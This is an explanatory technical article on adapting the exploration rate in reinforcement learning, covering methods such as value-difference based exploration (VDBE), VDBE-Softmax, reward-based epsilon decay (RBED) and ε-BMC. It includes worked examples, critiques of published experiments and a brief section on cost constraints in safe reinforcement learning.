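# Adaptive exploration rates in reinforcement learning: tuning from value estimates and adjusting for safety constraints

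## What does an exploration rate do, and why adapt it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as the position on a game board or the readings of a robot's sensors. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The agent tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

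A reinforcement learning agent learns only about what it tries. An agent that explores too little of its environment will make poor decisions, but continuing to explore means giving up reward it already knows how to get (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The exploration rate, ε, is the simplest way to control this trade-off. It is the probability that the agent picks an action at random instead of the one it rates best.

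### How the agent rates its actions

The rating is the action value, Q(s,a), which is the estimated total future reward from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

Here maxᵦ is the highest value among the actions b in the new state. The first two terms in the bracket add the reward received to the agent's best current guess about everything after it, giving a new estimate. Subtracting the old estimate leaves the temporal-difference error, or TD error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error applied in each update.

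Suppose the old value is 2.0, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 3.0 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the TD error is 1.7. With α = 0.1, the value moves from 2.0 to 2.17.

### Two ways of being random

An ε-greedy agent with m actions to choose from takes the one it rates best with probability 1 − ε + ε/m, and each of the others with probability ε/m. (The extra ε/m is there because the random draw can land on the best action too.)

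Softmax, also known as Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability depend on the values themselves:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σᵦ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and as τ approaches zero the agent takes the best one every time. Here are both rules on the same four values:

| Action | Q(s,a) | ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | Softmax, τ = 0.25 |
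|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2.0 | 85% | 86.7% |
| a₂ | 1.5 | 5% | 11.7% |
| a₃ | 1.0 | 5% | 1.6% |
| a₄ | 0.0 | 5% | 0.03% |

I

n this example the two agents take the best action about equally often, and the difference lies in how they spend the rest. The ε-greedy agent tries a₄ once in twenty visits, and the softmax agent about once in 3,400. If a₄ really is bad, softmax has saved a lot of wasted steps. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, recommends it on roughly those grounds: effort should go into telling the promising actions apart.

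But the 0.0 might only be the agent's initial estimate. In that case, softmax makes the mistake very hard to undo. Neither rule distinguishes an action the agent has tried many times from one it has hardly tried, according to the same textbook section. Softmax is also sensitive to the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the softmax agent at τ = 0.25 becomes almost perfectly greedy, while the ε-greedy agent behaves exactly as before because its choice depends only on which action ranks first.

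### Two demands that pull apart

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the action values converge to the correct ones with probability 1, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and learning rates that shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The agent does not have to choose its actions well, so one that always acted at random would learn the correct values while collecting very little reward.

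To collect reward, behaviour has to become greedy. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, combined this requirement with infinite exploration under the name GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Theorists still assume both conditions, as in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

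Designers usually try to serve both demands with a schedule, a formula that sets ε in advance. The plainest is a constant, say ε = 0.1 throughout. A linear schedule runs in a straight line from a starting value ε₀ to a final value ε₁ over n steps and then stays there. *Learning and interpreting policies for simultaneous entanglement requests in quantum networks* (2026) uses this form:

ε(t) = ε₀ + min(1, t/n) · (ε₁ − ε₀)

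An exponential schedule multiplies ε by a fixed factor β, slightly below 1, at every step, so ε(t) = ε₀βᵗ, often with a floor. A power-law schedule divides a constant by a power of a count. For example, Singh and colleagues use ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c lies between 0 and 1.

A constant ε meets the first requirement, that exploration never ends, but fails the second, that ε approach zero. It does keep the agent able to adapt if the environment changes. A linear schedule that ends at zero fails the first requirement, and one that ends above zero fails the second. Exponential decay without a floor fails the first because, although ε never reaches zero, the expected number of random actions over an infinite lifetime is finite. Starting from ε = 1, that number is 1/(1 − β), or 10,000 for β = 0.9999. The power law meets both requirements, because the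 sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound even as its terms approach zero.

That guarantee means little in practice. With c = 0.5, a million visits to a state produce about seven random choices, so if the state has four actions, each is chosen at random fewer than twice on average. The theorem describes the limit, so it doesn't help in choosing a schedule for a run of fifty thousand steps.

Experiments don't settle the choice either. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, compared schedules on CartPole, a small simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Among exponential schedules, β = 0.9999 did best. Larger values of β left the agent too random, and smaller ones left it stuck with a poor policy.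 An inverse schedule had the highest average reward of all, but it did very badly once they changed how the agent reused stored experience. Results varied widely from run to run, and they concluded that the best schedule is "highly task-dependent".

### What a clock leaves out

Michel Tokic had a more basic objection to time-based schedules, which is that elapsed time is a poor measure of what the agent has learned in a given state. For example, *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses a linear schedule that lowers ε from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps. If an agent first reaches some distant state at step 900,000, its ε is about 0.11 by then. It knows nothing about that state, yet it will mostly choose the actions its untested estimates favour. It also still acts at random about one time in nine in the starting state, which it may have visited thousands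 of times.

The mismatch is starker in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), where ε falls between the same two values over the first 2,000 of 100,000 steps, but learning begins only after the agent has collected 2,000 transitions. So ε has finished falling before the network makes its first update. That may work well on the paper's tasks, but the decline in ε cannot be a response to anything the agent has learned.

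Hand-set schedules like these are still common. The training code for *CoupVisor* (2026), a decision-support system, fixes a decay factor of 0.995 for both ε and the softmax temperature. At that rate, ε takes about 600 decay steps to fall from 1.0 to its floor of 0.05. The default run is 200 episodes (complete attempts at the task), so if ε decayed once per episode, it would still be near 0.37 when training ended.

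*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) tested whether the exploration schedule mattered for a DQN that chose the transmission power for each user of a base station. The default schedule lowered ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over 25,000 steps, half the training run, and the alternatives stretched the decline over 90, 95, 98 or 99% of the run. With three users, and so 64 possible joint actions, the final rewards all fell between 195 and 196 (p = 0.96). With five users and 1,024 joint actions, the averages ranged from 278 to 304 (p = 0.002), and the slowest decline gave the highest.

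Iradukunda and colleagues conclude from this that a large set of actions needs longer exploration, but the results support that only weakly. The 98% schedule, almost identical to the best one, came last, and the fastest decline came second. The spread between runs was around 60 points, with five runs per setting, so the small p-value probably comes from counting many episodes of the same run as separate observations. Exploration is also easy in this task because the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In most problems, a poor early choice can keep the agent away from whole regions of the state space, so a badly timed schedule should do more damage.

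Tokic's own remedy, value-difference based exploration (VDBE), drops the clock and sets ε in each state from recent changes in Q.

### When some actions are unsafe

To account for safety, the agent receives a cost c alongside the reward. The cost is usually zero, and positive when something unsafe happens, such as a robot striking a person. The designer sets a cost limit d on J_c(π), the expected cumulative cost of a policy π. The resulting problem, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), is to find the policy that maximises expected cumulative reward J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. A cost critic, Qc(s,a), estimates the future cost that follows from taking action a in state s, as Q(s,a) does for reward. The behaviour policy collects the data and may explore more than the policy the agent is learning. Ordinary Q-learning, for example, collects data with an ε-greedy policy while learning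 the greedy one.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against simply subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because nobody can tell before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small makes the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may keep it from learning anything. Many CMDP methods use a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, during training.

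Because the constraint applies to cost in expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in some episodes. A common limit in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, is 25. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages exactly 25, so it satisfies the constraint. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that standard CMDP methods do not guarantee safety on any single trajectory.

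The gap between behaviour policy and learned policy also matters, because the best action can depend on how much the agent explores. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action leads to a place where a random action does a lot of harm. For an agent that never explores, going there is the better choice, worth 75.8 against 74.9 for the alternative. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, going there is worth 58.6 and the alternative is slightly better at 58.8. Q-learning aims to learn the values for an agent that never explores, however the agent behaves while learning, so its greedy choice will keep leading to the place where its own random actions do the most harm.

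A constraint violation, meaning cost above d, can occur in the finished policy or during training. An agent can crash a thousand times while learning a policy that never crashes, which is usually acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of violation, using the average cost over all of training to measure those that occur during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that significant violations occur during training with many methods, particularly when the agent explores new states or actions.

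Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning concerns only the finished policy. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for a policy with zero safety cost, whereas most work tolerates some. They explicitly exclude safe exploration because they assume that training takes place in simulation or a controlled environment where violations do no harm.

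## How can changes in value estimates set the exploration rate?

Tokic described VDBE in *Adaptive ε-Greedy Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Based on Value Differences* (2010). The idea is that if the action values in a state are still changing, the agent has more to learn there and should explore. Once they settle, it can mostly take the action it rates highest. The agent therefore keeps a separate exploration rate ε(s) for each state.

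### The update, step by step

Every ε(s) starts at 1, so the agent's first action in any state is random. After taking action a in state s, the agent does the following:

1. It updates Q(s,a) as usual. The value moves by αTD, the learning rate times the TD error.
2. It turns the size of that move into a number f between 0 and 1, using f = (1 − exp(−|αTD|/σ)) / (1 + exp(−|αTD|/σ)).
3. It moves ε(s) part of the way towards f, using ε(s) ← δf + (1 − δ)ε(s).

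The inverse sensitivity σ sets how large a change in the value estimate must be to produce a large f. The update weight δ sets how far ε(s) shifts on each visit.

The formula for f comes from softmax. It treats the old and new values of Q(s,a) as the values of two competing actions, with σ as the temperature, and f is the gap between the two actions' probabilities. If the value hasn't changed, both probabilities are 50%, so f is 0. If it has changed by much more than σ, the probabilities are nearly 100% and 0%, so f is close to 1. An increase and a decrease of the same size give the same f.

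Suppose a state has four actions, σ is 1 and δ is one over the number of actions, or 0.25. On the first visit, the value of the chosen action changes by 1. The two probabilities are then 73% and 27%, f is about 0.46, and ε(s) falls from 1 to 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.87. If the next two visits change a value by 0.5 and then 0.1, ε(s) falls to 0.71 and then 0.55. If a surprise on the fourth visit then changes a value by 3, f is about 0.91 and ε(s) rises to 0.64, an increase that none of the schedules in the previous section could produce.

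### What the two constants do

Each update mixes a little of the new f into the old ε(s), so ε(s) is a running average of recent values of f, and δ determines how quickly older values lose weight. Tokic suggested setting δ to roughly one over the number of actions. Cruz, Wüppen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* that this weight lets every action contribute about equally, since each update reflects only the action the agent has just taken.

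The choice of σ is harder. Here is f for three sizes of value change:

| Change in value | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

With a very small σ, almost any change in the value estimates pushes f close to 1, so the agent keeps acting at random as long as its values change at all. With a very large σ, f stays near zero however much the values change, so ε(s) shrinks by the factor 1 − δ on every visit. This is again an exponential schedule, but it depends on visits to the state instead of total time. If δ is one over the number of actions, the expected number of random choices in the state adds up to the number of actions, so an agent with four actions makes about four random choices there and then always acts greedily.

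Because f depends only on the ratio of the change in value to σ, σ must be ten times larger to give the same behaviour if every reward is ten times larger. The learning rate also affects f because it scales the change. In the earlier Q-learning example, α was 0.1, so the TD error of 1.7 moved the value by only 0.17, which gives an f of 0.08 with σ = 1. With α = 0.8, the same error would give an f of 0.59.

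VDBE doesn't guarantee either half of the GLIE condition. If the values settle quickly, ε(s) shrinks so fast that the agent makes only finitely many more random choices, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof no longer applies. If noisy rewards keep the values moving, ε(s) may never reach zero. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, describe VDBE and its successors as heuristic for this kind of reason, since the rule is plausible but Tokic did not derive it from a model of the agent's uncertainty.

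### The bandit test

Tokic tested VDBE on 2,000 random multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine, each with an unknown average payout. Each problem had ten arms, and the agent had 1,000 plays. The arms' average payouts came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so random play earns about zero, while the best of ten arms pays about 1.54 on average.

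| Method | Average reward, best setting | Reward at play 1,000, worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| VDBE | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Softmax | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| ε-greedy | 1.35 | 0.00 |

With good settings, VDBE beats softmax by only about 3%, so a designer who has time to tune the temperature loses little by using softmax.

The larger difference is in the worst case. An agent earns a reward of 0.00 by pulling arms at random, which ε-greedy does at ε = 1 and softmax does at a very high temperature. Nobody would choose ε = 1 for a whole run, so the comparison is a bit unfair to ε-greedy. A bad temperature is easier to choose by accident, because the right one depends on the size of the rewards.

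VDBE would also do badly with a small enough σ, which would keep ε near 1 for all 1,000 plays, so the 1.30 partly reflects the range of σ that Tokic tried. But setting σ far too high does little harm here, because the agent still makes about ten random pulls before it becomes greedy. The result is good evidence that VDBE tolerates a wide range of settings on this problem.

The bandit test is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. A bandit has one state and so only one ε, but the main reason to use VDBE is that different states need different amounts of exploration. A bandit also has no later states, whereas in a longer task Q(s,a) changes whenever the agent revises its estimates for later states, even if nothing about the immediate reward has changed. The payouts were also stationary (their averages stayed the same), so the agent never had to start exploring again after settling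 down.

### Choosing which action to try

VDBE sets how often the agent explores, but it chooses exploratory actions uniformly at random, so it wastes steps on bad actions as ordinary ε-greedy does. Softmax wastes fewer steps, but *Gradient Algorithms for Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs* (Tokic and Palm, 2012) notes that it's hard to make a softmax agent usually choose the best action but still sometimes try others.

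Marco Wiering had already combined ε-greedy and softmax exploration in 1999, under the name Max-Boltzmann exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it rates best, and with probability ε it draws an action from the softmax distribution. The designer can then choose separately how often the agent explores and how strongly exploration favours actions with higher estimated values, but has to tune a second parameter.

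*Exploration Methods for Connectionist Q-learning in Bomberman* (Groot Kormelink, Drugan and Wiering, 2018) tested Max-Boltzmann on a maze game in which the agent has to blow up three opponents. The agent used a small neural network to estimate its action values. After a million training games, it won 88% of its test games with Max-Boltzmann, 86% with an ε that declined over time and 79% with a constant ε of 0.3. The agent gained 100 points for killing an opponent and lost 300 for dying, and its average scores differed more than its win rates, at 96, 66 and 3 points respectively.

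These results are averages over 20 runs, and the agent didn't explore in the test games, so the differences reflect what it had learned. But Max-Boltzmann pulled ahead only in the last tenth of training. Its temperature fell from 200 to 1 on a fixed schedule and was high enough for most of the run to make exploratory actions close to uniformly random, so its advantage depended on that schedule.

VDBE-Softmax, which Tokic and Palm introduced in 2011, is Max-Boltzmann exploration with an ε(s) that follows the value changes. Tokic and Palm rescale the values in each state so that they lie between −1 and 1, and fix the temperature at 1. Take the four values from the softmax example in the previous section, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.0. After rescaling they become 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and an exploratory step chooses the four actions with these probabilities:

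| Action | Q(s,a) | VDBE | VDBE-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2.0 | 25% | 47% |
| a₂ | 1.5 | 25% | 29% |
| a₃ | 1.0 | 25% | 17% |
| a₄ | 0.0 | 25% | 6% |

When the values are rescaled to fill the range from −1 to 1, softmax always makes the best action about 7.4 times as likely as the worst, regardless of the units of reward. But if four actions have values between 2.00 and 2.01, rescaling stretches that difference to the full range, and the agent favours the top action as strongly as it would if the values were far apart.

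Tokic and Palm also changed the formula for f to 1 − exp(−|αTD|/σ). In the earlier example, this gives 0.63 instead of 0.46, and ε(s) falls to 0.91 instead of 0.87. For small changes, the new f is almost twice the old one, so a σ that suits VDBE won't necessarily suit VDBE-Softmax.

According to Amin and colleagues, VDBE-Softmax generally did better than ε-greedy, softmax and plain VDBE in Tokic and Palm's 2011 experiments. These used a cliff-walking task and bandit-like worlds with fixed and random rewards. In *Dealing with uncertainty*, Zangirolami and Borrotti (2023) point out that the comparison is limited because the ε-greedy agents had a constant ε. An adaptive method should also beat a simple schedule that lowers ε over time, since both can explore early and stop later.

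### A robot cleaning a table

Cruz and colleagues compared the same four methods on a simulated robot arm that had to wipe both halves of a table with a goblet on one side. The robot had seven actions, such as picking up an object, moving left and cleaning. It received a reward of 1 for finishing the job and −0.01 for each step that didn't end the episode. A mistake, such as wiping where the goblet stood, ended the episode with a reward of −1. The shortest solution takes 15 actions, so the highest possible return is 1 − 14 × 0.01 = 0.86.

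For each setting they trained 20 agents for 1,000 episodes, with two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA. SARSA updates a value using the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. They tried five values of ε from 0.01 to 0.2, six temperatures from 0.0001 to 10, and six values of σ from 0.001 to 100.

With their best settings, softmax, VDBE and VDBE-Softmax all ended at or close to 0.86. The ε-greedy agents never did better than about 0.7 with Q-learning and 0.6 with SARSA. VDBE-Softmax reached its final level somewhat faster than softmax and VDBE, after about 280 episodes with Q-learning and 300 with SARSA, compared with around 350 for the other two.

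The gap between 0.86 and 0.7 is probably weak evidence about which agents learned the task. Cruz and colleagues measured reward during training, when the ε-greedy agents were still making random moves. At ε = 0.05, an agent that has learned the 15-step solution perfectly will make at least one random choice in more than half of its episodes. If one episode in twelve fails as a result, the average drops from 0.86 to about 0.7. A schedule that lowered ε to zero would have removed this handicap, but the comparison didn't include one.

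In the experiment, plain VDBE did well with Q-learning when σ was at least 0.1, and with SARSA when it was at least 1. Below those values, learning became very slow or failed, because random actions made the values oscillate, the oscillation kept ε high, and a high ε produced more random actions. SARSA is especially prone to this loop because a random next action directly changes the value it learns from.

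VDBE-Softmax worked well at every σ tested, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that it is robust to parameter changes. Their low temperature may explain much of this robustness. They used τ = 0.001, whereas Tokic and Palm rescaled the values and used τ = 1. At τ = 0.001, an action whose value is just 0.01 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. An exploratory step then nearly always picks the greedy action, so how often the agent explores hardly matters.

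Those agents may have found the solution because the task doesn't need much deliberate exploration. Relatively greedy settings did best for every method. If the action values started at zero, the small penalty for each step would have left untried actions with higher estimated values than tried ones until the robot first reached the goal.

### Does σ still need tuning?

Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2022), in *A Robust Exploration Strategy in Reinforcement Learning Based on Temporal Difference Error*, object that the designer must still tune σ in VDBE and VDBE-Softmax. Their alternative, RES, keeps a running average of the TD errors for each action, along with two counters. After every action, RES shrinks both counters by 10%, then adds 1 to the first if the latest TD error is no larger in size than the running average, or to the second if it is larger. The exploration rate is the first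 counter divided by the sum of the two.

The running average keeps the sign of each error, so random ups and downs tend to cancel out and a consistent rise or fall remains. When the agent explores, it favours the actions with the highest running averages, which have recently turned out better than it expected.

Hajar and colleagues compared RES with VDBE-Softmax, softmax and ε-greedy on ten-armed bandits, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. VDBE-Softmax did well early on, but RES had the highest average reward in the long run. RES also adapted well when the payouts changed halfway through 2,000 plays, a case that Tokic's original test did not cover.

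The comparison probably wasn't fair to VDBE-Softmax. Hajar and colleagues tuned ε-greedy and softmax for their own task, but they took VDBE's setting from Tokic's 2010 experiment, where payouts centred on 0 instead of 10 and f had its older form. The result may therefore reflect a poor choice of σ more than a weakness in the method. Still, if a σ chosen for one bandit problem isn't reliable on another, that supports their complaint. RES also requires a designer to choose constants, such as the 10% decay and the smoothing weight for the running average.

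### Replacing the table with a neural network

An agent with a table of values can store an exploration rate ε(s) next to each state's entries. That doesn't work for an agent that learns from camera images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. A neural network also shares its weights across states, so an update based on one experience changes the values of many other states.

One way to avoid this is to use a single ε for the whole network. Groot Kormelink and colleagues tried this in Bomberman. They averaged the TD error over each of the last two blocks of 10,000 games and set ε to 1 minus the smaller average divided by the larger, with a minimum of 0.05. Averages of 10 and 8, for example, would give an ε of 0.2. This agent had the best win rate for the first 800,000 games, but then its performance became unstable. It finished with 86% wins and 32 points, compared with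 96 points for Max-Boltzmann.

Groot Kormelink and colleagues suspect the problem lies in how the rule computes ε, but they left the exact cause for later work. One possibility is that the rule responds the same way to rising and falling errors. If the network starts to get worse, ε goes up, and the extra random moves may lead to unfamiliar positions where the errors are even larger.

Zangirolami and Borrotti adapted VDBE to deep recurrent Q-learning, in which the network has a memory of recent images as well as the current one. They replaced αTD with the difference between the network's value for the best action before and after an update, and used this to adjust one ε shared by all states. (Their printed formula omits the absolute value, so as written, a fall in value would reduce ε.) The update can still respond to learning, but because ε is shared, it can no longer give unfamiliar states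 more exploration than familiar ones.

They tested it in a driving simulator, with a car moving at constant speed through a residential neighbourhood. The agent chose among five steering angles and earned more reward the closer it stayed to the centre of the road. Training lasted a million steps, with σ = 1, δ = 0.2 and a softmax temperature of 0.1. They repeated the whole comparison with two sizes of replay buffer, the store of past episodes from which the network learns. They then ran each agent 30 times from each of ten new starting points and counted how often it avoided a collision:

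| Method | Exploration rate | Exploratory action | No collision, 1,000-episode buffer | No collision, 2,000-episode buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | constant, 0.05 | uniform | 59.8% | 35.7% |
| ε-greedy | declining, 1 to 0.01 | uniform | 49.0% | 44.5% |
| VDBE | adaptive | uniform | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| ε-BMC | adaptive | uniform | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Softmax | none | softmax | 82.3% | 75.9% |
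| Max-Boltzmann | constant, 0.05 | softmax | 84.1% | 69.3% |
| VDBE-Softmax | adaptive | softmax | 87.5% | 75.9% |

Unlike the robot study, this one included a declining schedule, and VDBE beat it with both buffers. But it's hard to say how much of VDBE-Softmax's success came from adapting ε. With the smaller buffer, replacing a constant ε with VDBE gained 2 percentage points when exploratory actions were uniform and 3 when they came from softmax, while replacing uniform actions with softmax gained about 25. With the larger buffer, adapting ε gained 33 points with uniform actions and 7 with softmax. (ε-BMC, Gimelfarb and colleagues' own method, sets ε by Bayesian inference.)

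With the smaller buffer, VDBE-Softmax avoided collisions 26 points more often than VDBE. This is also odd, because Zangirolami and Borrotti report that the adaptive methods kept ε very low, even close to zero. An agent with an ε that low takes hardly any exploratory actions, so how it chooses them shouldn't matter much. The formula would produce such a low ε if each network update changed the values only slightly. With δ = 0.2, ε would then fall from 1 to below 0.01 in 21 updates.

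The difference might come from the short early period when ε was still high, or from chance. Each combination of method and buffer appears to have had only one trained agent, and two agents with identical settings can perform quite differently. A 3-point gap, like the one between VDBE-Softmax and Max-Boltzmann, is too small to rank the methods.

Even with a table, VDBE only raises exploration in the state where the agent already is. Whatever the value of σ, it can't send the agent to a distant state where the values are still changing. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) uses the same signal to reach such states. It trains a separate exploration policy whose reward is the absolute TD error of the main agent's value estimates. Because this policy maximises total reward over time, it can learn to pass through familiar states to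 reach ones where the estimates are still poor.

This reward keeps changing, because an action that produces a large error now may produce none once the main agent has learned from it. The method therefore includes the parameters of the main agent's network in the exploration policy's state, so that the policy can account for what the main agent has already learned.

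## How can observed returns set the exploration rate?

VDBE lowers ε once an agent's value estimates stop changing, but estimates can settle while the agent is still doing badly. Several other methods use the agent's returns instead, and the simplest needs only a few extra lines of code.

### Waiting for a better score

Reward-based epsilon decay, which Maroti (2019) proposed in *RBED*, lowers ε only when the reward from an episode reaches a threshold. It then raises the threshold, so the agent must score higher before ε falls again. An agent that learns slowly therefore explores for longer.

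The worked example is CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive episodes reaches 195. Maroti starts ε at 1 and the threshold at 0. Each time the agent meets the threshold, ε falls by 1/195 and the threshold rises by 1, so ε reaches 0 after 195 successes.

These settings need hardly any tuning, but only because CartPole has a known target score. The rule also uses only the latest episode, so a single lucky one lowers ε, and nothing raises it again. An agent that moves the cart at random lasts about 20 steps on average, so the first twenty or so reductions are not evidence of learning.

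A bigger problem is that exploration can keep the agent's score below the threshold it must reach before the rule reduces ε. When the threshold reaches 98, ε is about 0.5, so the agent has to balance the pole for 98 steps while picking half of its actions at random. CartPole tolerates this fairly well because it has only two actions, so a random pick matches the agent's preferred one half of the time. In a task where one wrong move ends the episode, the agent might never reach the next threshold, however much it had learned.

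The evidence for the method is thin. Maroti averaged 20 runs on this one task, using an agent that estimates values from its most similar past experiences, and reports an improvement of "over 500%" in its ability to solve the task within 500 episodes. Maroti gives no counts for this figure. If it refers to those 20 runs and means a sixfold increase, exponential decay solved the task in at most three of them, so the baseline may have had a bad decay rate. When exponential decay did succeed, it solved the task sooner than the new rule. Maroti also says that the new rule beats exponential decay "in every way" with a DQN, but gives no numbers to support this.

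### Treating ε as a belief

In *ε-BMC*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee start from the formula for updating action values. They use expected SARSA, which replaces the single next action in SARSA's update with an average over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. For an ε-greedy agent, the average splits neatly into two parts:

G = (1 − ε) G_greedy + ε G_uniform

G_greedy = r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b)

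G_uniform = r + γ meanᵦ Q(s′,b)

The first target is the one Q-learning uses. The second assumes that the agent will choose its next action completely at random.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the four actions in the next state have values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The highest value is 3 and the mean is 1.5, so G_greedy is 3.70 and G_uniform is 2.35. With ε = 0.2, expected SARSA moves the old value towards 0.8 × 3.70 + 0.2 × 2.35 = 3.43.

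Gimelfarb and colleagues treat the two targets as rival models of the return. The greedy model trusts the agent's current values, and the uniform model assumes they say nothing about which action is best. On this reading, ε is the weight that the agent gives to the uniform model, and it can update that weight by Bayes' rule, as it would any other belief. (BMC stands for Bayesian model combination.)

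Since the right weight is uncertain, they describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, u and g, which work roughly like counts of past evidence for the uniform and the greedy model. The exploration rate is the mean of the distribution, ε = u/(u + g). After each action, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates both targets and the mixture G, and records G as its observed return.
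2. It works out how probable G was under each model. Each model predicts a return centred on its own target, with a spread estimated from all the returns so far. Call the two probabilities e_uniform and e_greedy.
3. It updates u and g by Bayes' rule, and so obtains a new ε.

The exact distribution becomes more complicated with every observation, so the method replaces it each time with the single Beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. After some rearranging, the new exploration rate is

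ε_new = ε × [1 + (e_uniform/ē − 1) / (u + g + 1)]

where ē = ε e_uniform + (1 − ε) e_greedy is the average of the two probabilities. If the uniform model predicted the return better than this average, ε rises, and otherwise it falls. With u = 1 and g = 3, for example, ε is 0.25. If the return had a probability of 0.1 under the uniform model and 0.3 under the greedy one, ē is 0.25 and ε falls to 0.22.

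The sum u + g sets the strength of the agent's initial belief. In the extreme case where every return completely rules out the uniform model, ε after t steps is u/(u + g + t). It then falls to 0.01 after about 100 steps if u and g both start close to 1, but only after about 98,000 steps if both start close to 1,000.

### Why ε never rises again

The "observed return" in step 1 is the mixture G, which the agent has just calculated using ε, rather than a sum of rewards it has collected. When ε is below one half, G is always closer to the greedy target than to the uniform one. In the example above, G is 3.43, which is 0.27 from the greedy target and 1.08 from the uniform one. The greedy model therefore appears to have made the better prediction, so ε falls, and the next mixture is even closer to the greedy target.

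In their main theorem, Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that ε converges if it starts at or below one half, because it then never rises. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that ε cannot increase when the environment changes. The latest reward doesn't directly affect which model fits better, because it appears in both targets and in the mixture and so cancels out. The distance between the targets is γ times the gap between the highest and the average action value in the next state. Rewards can influence ε only indirectly, by changing the action values or the estimated spread of returns.

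Suppose an action that used to give a high reward suddenly gives none. The TD error is large, so VDBE raises ε in that state if σ is small enough. With ε-BMC, the drop in reward can at most slow the decline of ε.

Above one half, the same argument applies in reverse. The mixture is always closer to the uniform target, so ε can only rise. At exactly one half, the two distances are equal, the models tie, and ε never changes, so an agent that starts with u = g stays at 0.5. Gimelfarb and colleagues set g to u + 0.01 in all of their experiments. They don't explain the extra 0.01, but it is almost certainly there to break the tie.

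Zangirolami and Borrotti list both parameters as 25 for their driving agent, yet report that its ε was close to zero after a few epochs, which can't happen under the original update. Either their table omits a small difference between the two parameters, or their program used something other than the mixture as its observation. Their good results for ε-BMC may therefore come from a slightly different method.

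The theorem shows that ε settles down, but not that the agent has found a good policy by then. A gap between the best action's value and the average drives ε down, and that gap can appear because the agent has learned something or because its early estimates are wrong.

### Tests of ε-BMC

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to visit a series of subgoals, CartPole, and a supply chain in which the agent decided how much a factory should produce and ship to a warehouse facing random demand. They ran each experiment 100 times, both with a table of values and with a DQN. The comparison included five constant values of ε, nine declining schedules and VDBE with seven values of σ.

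They measured performance with exploration switched off, so random moves during testing couldn't distort the scores as they may have in the robot experiment. ε-BMC eventually matched or beat every alternative, though it didn't always converge first. With a table of values, it converged slightly later than VDBE on the grid but still beat all the fixed schedules. On the supply chain, it converged later than the schedule ε = ½(t + 1)^−0.25, where t is the episode number, but beat VDBE by a large margin.

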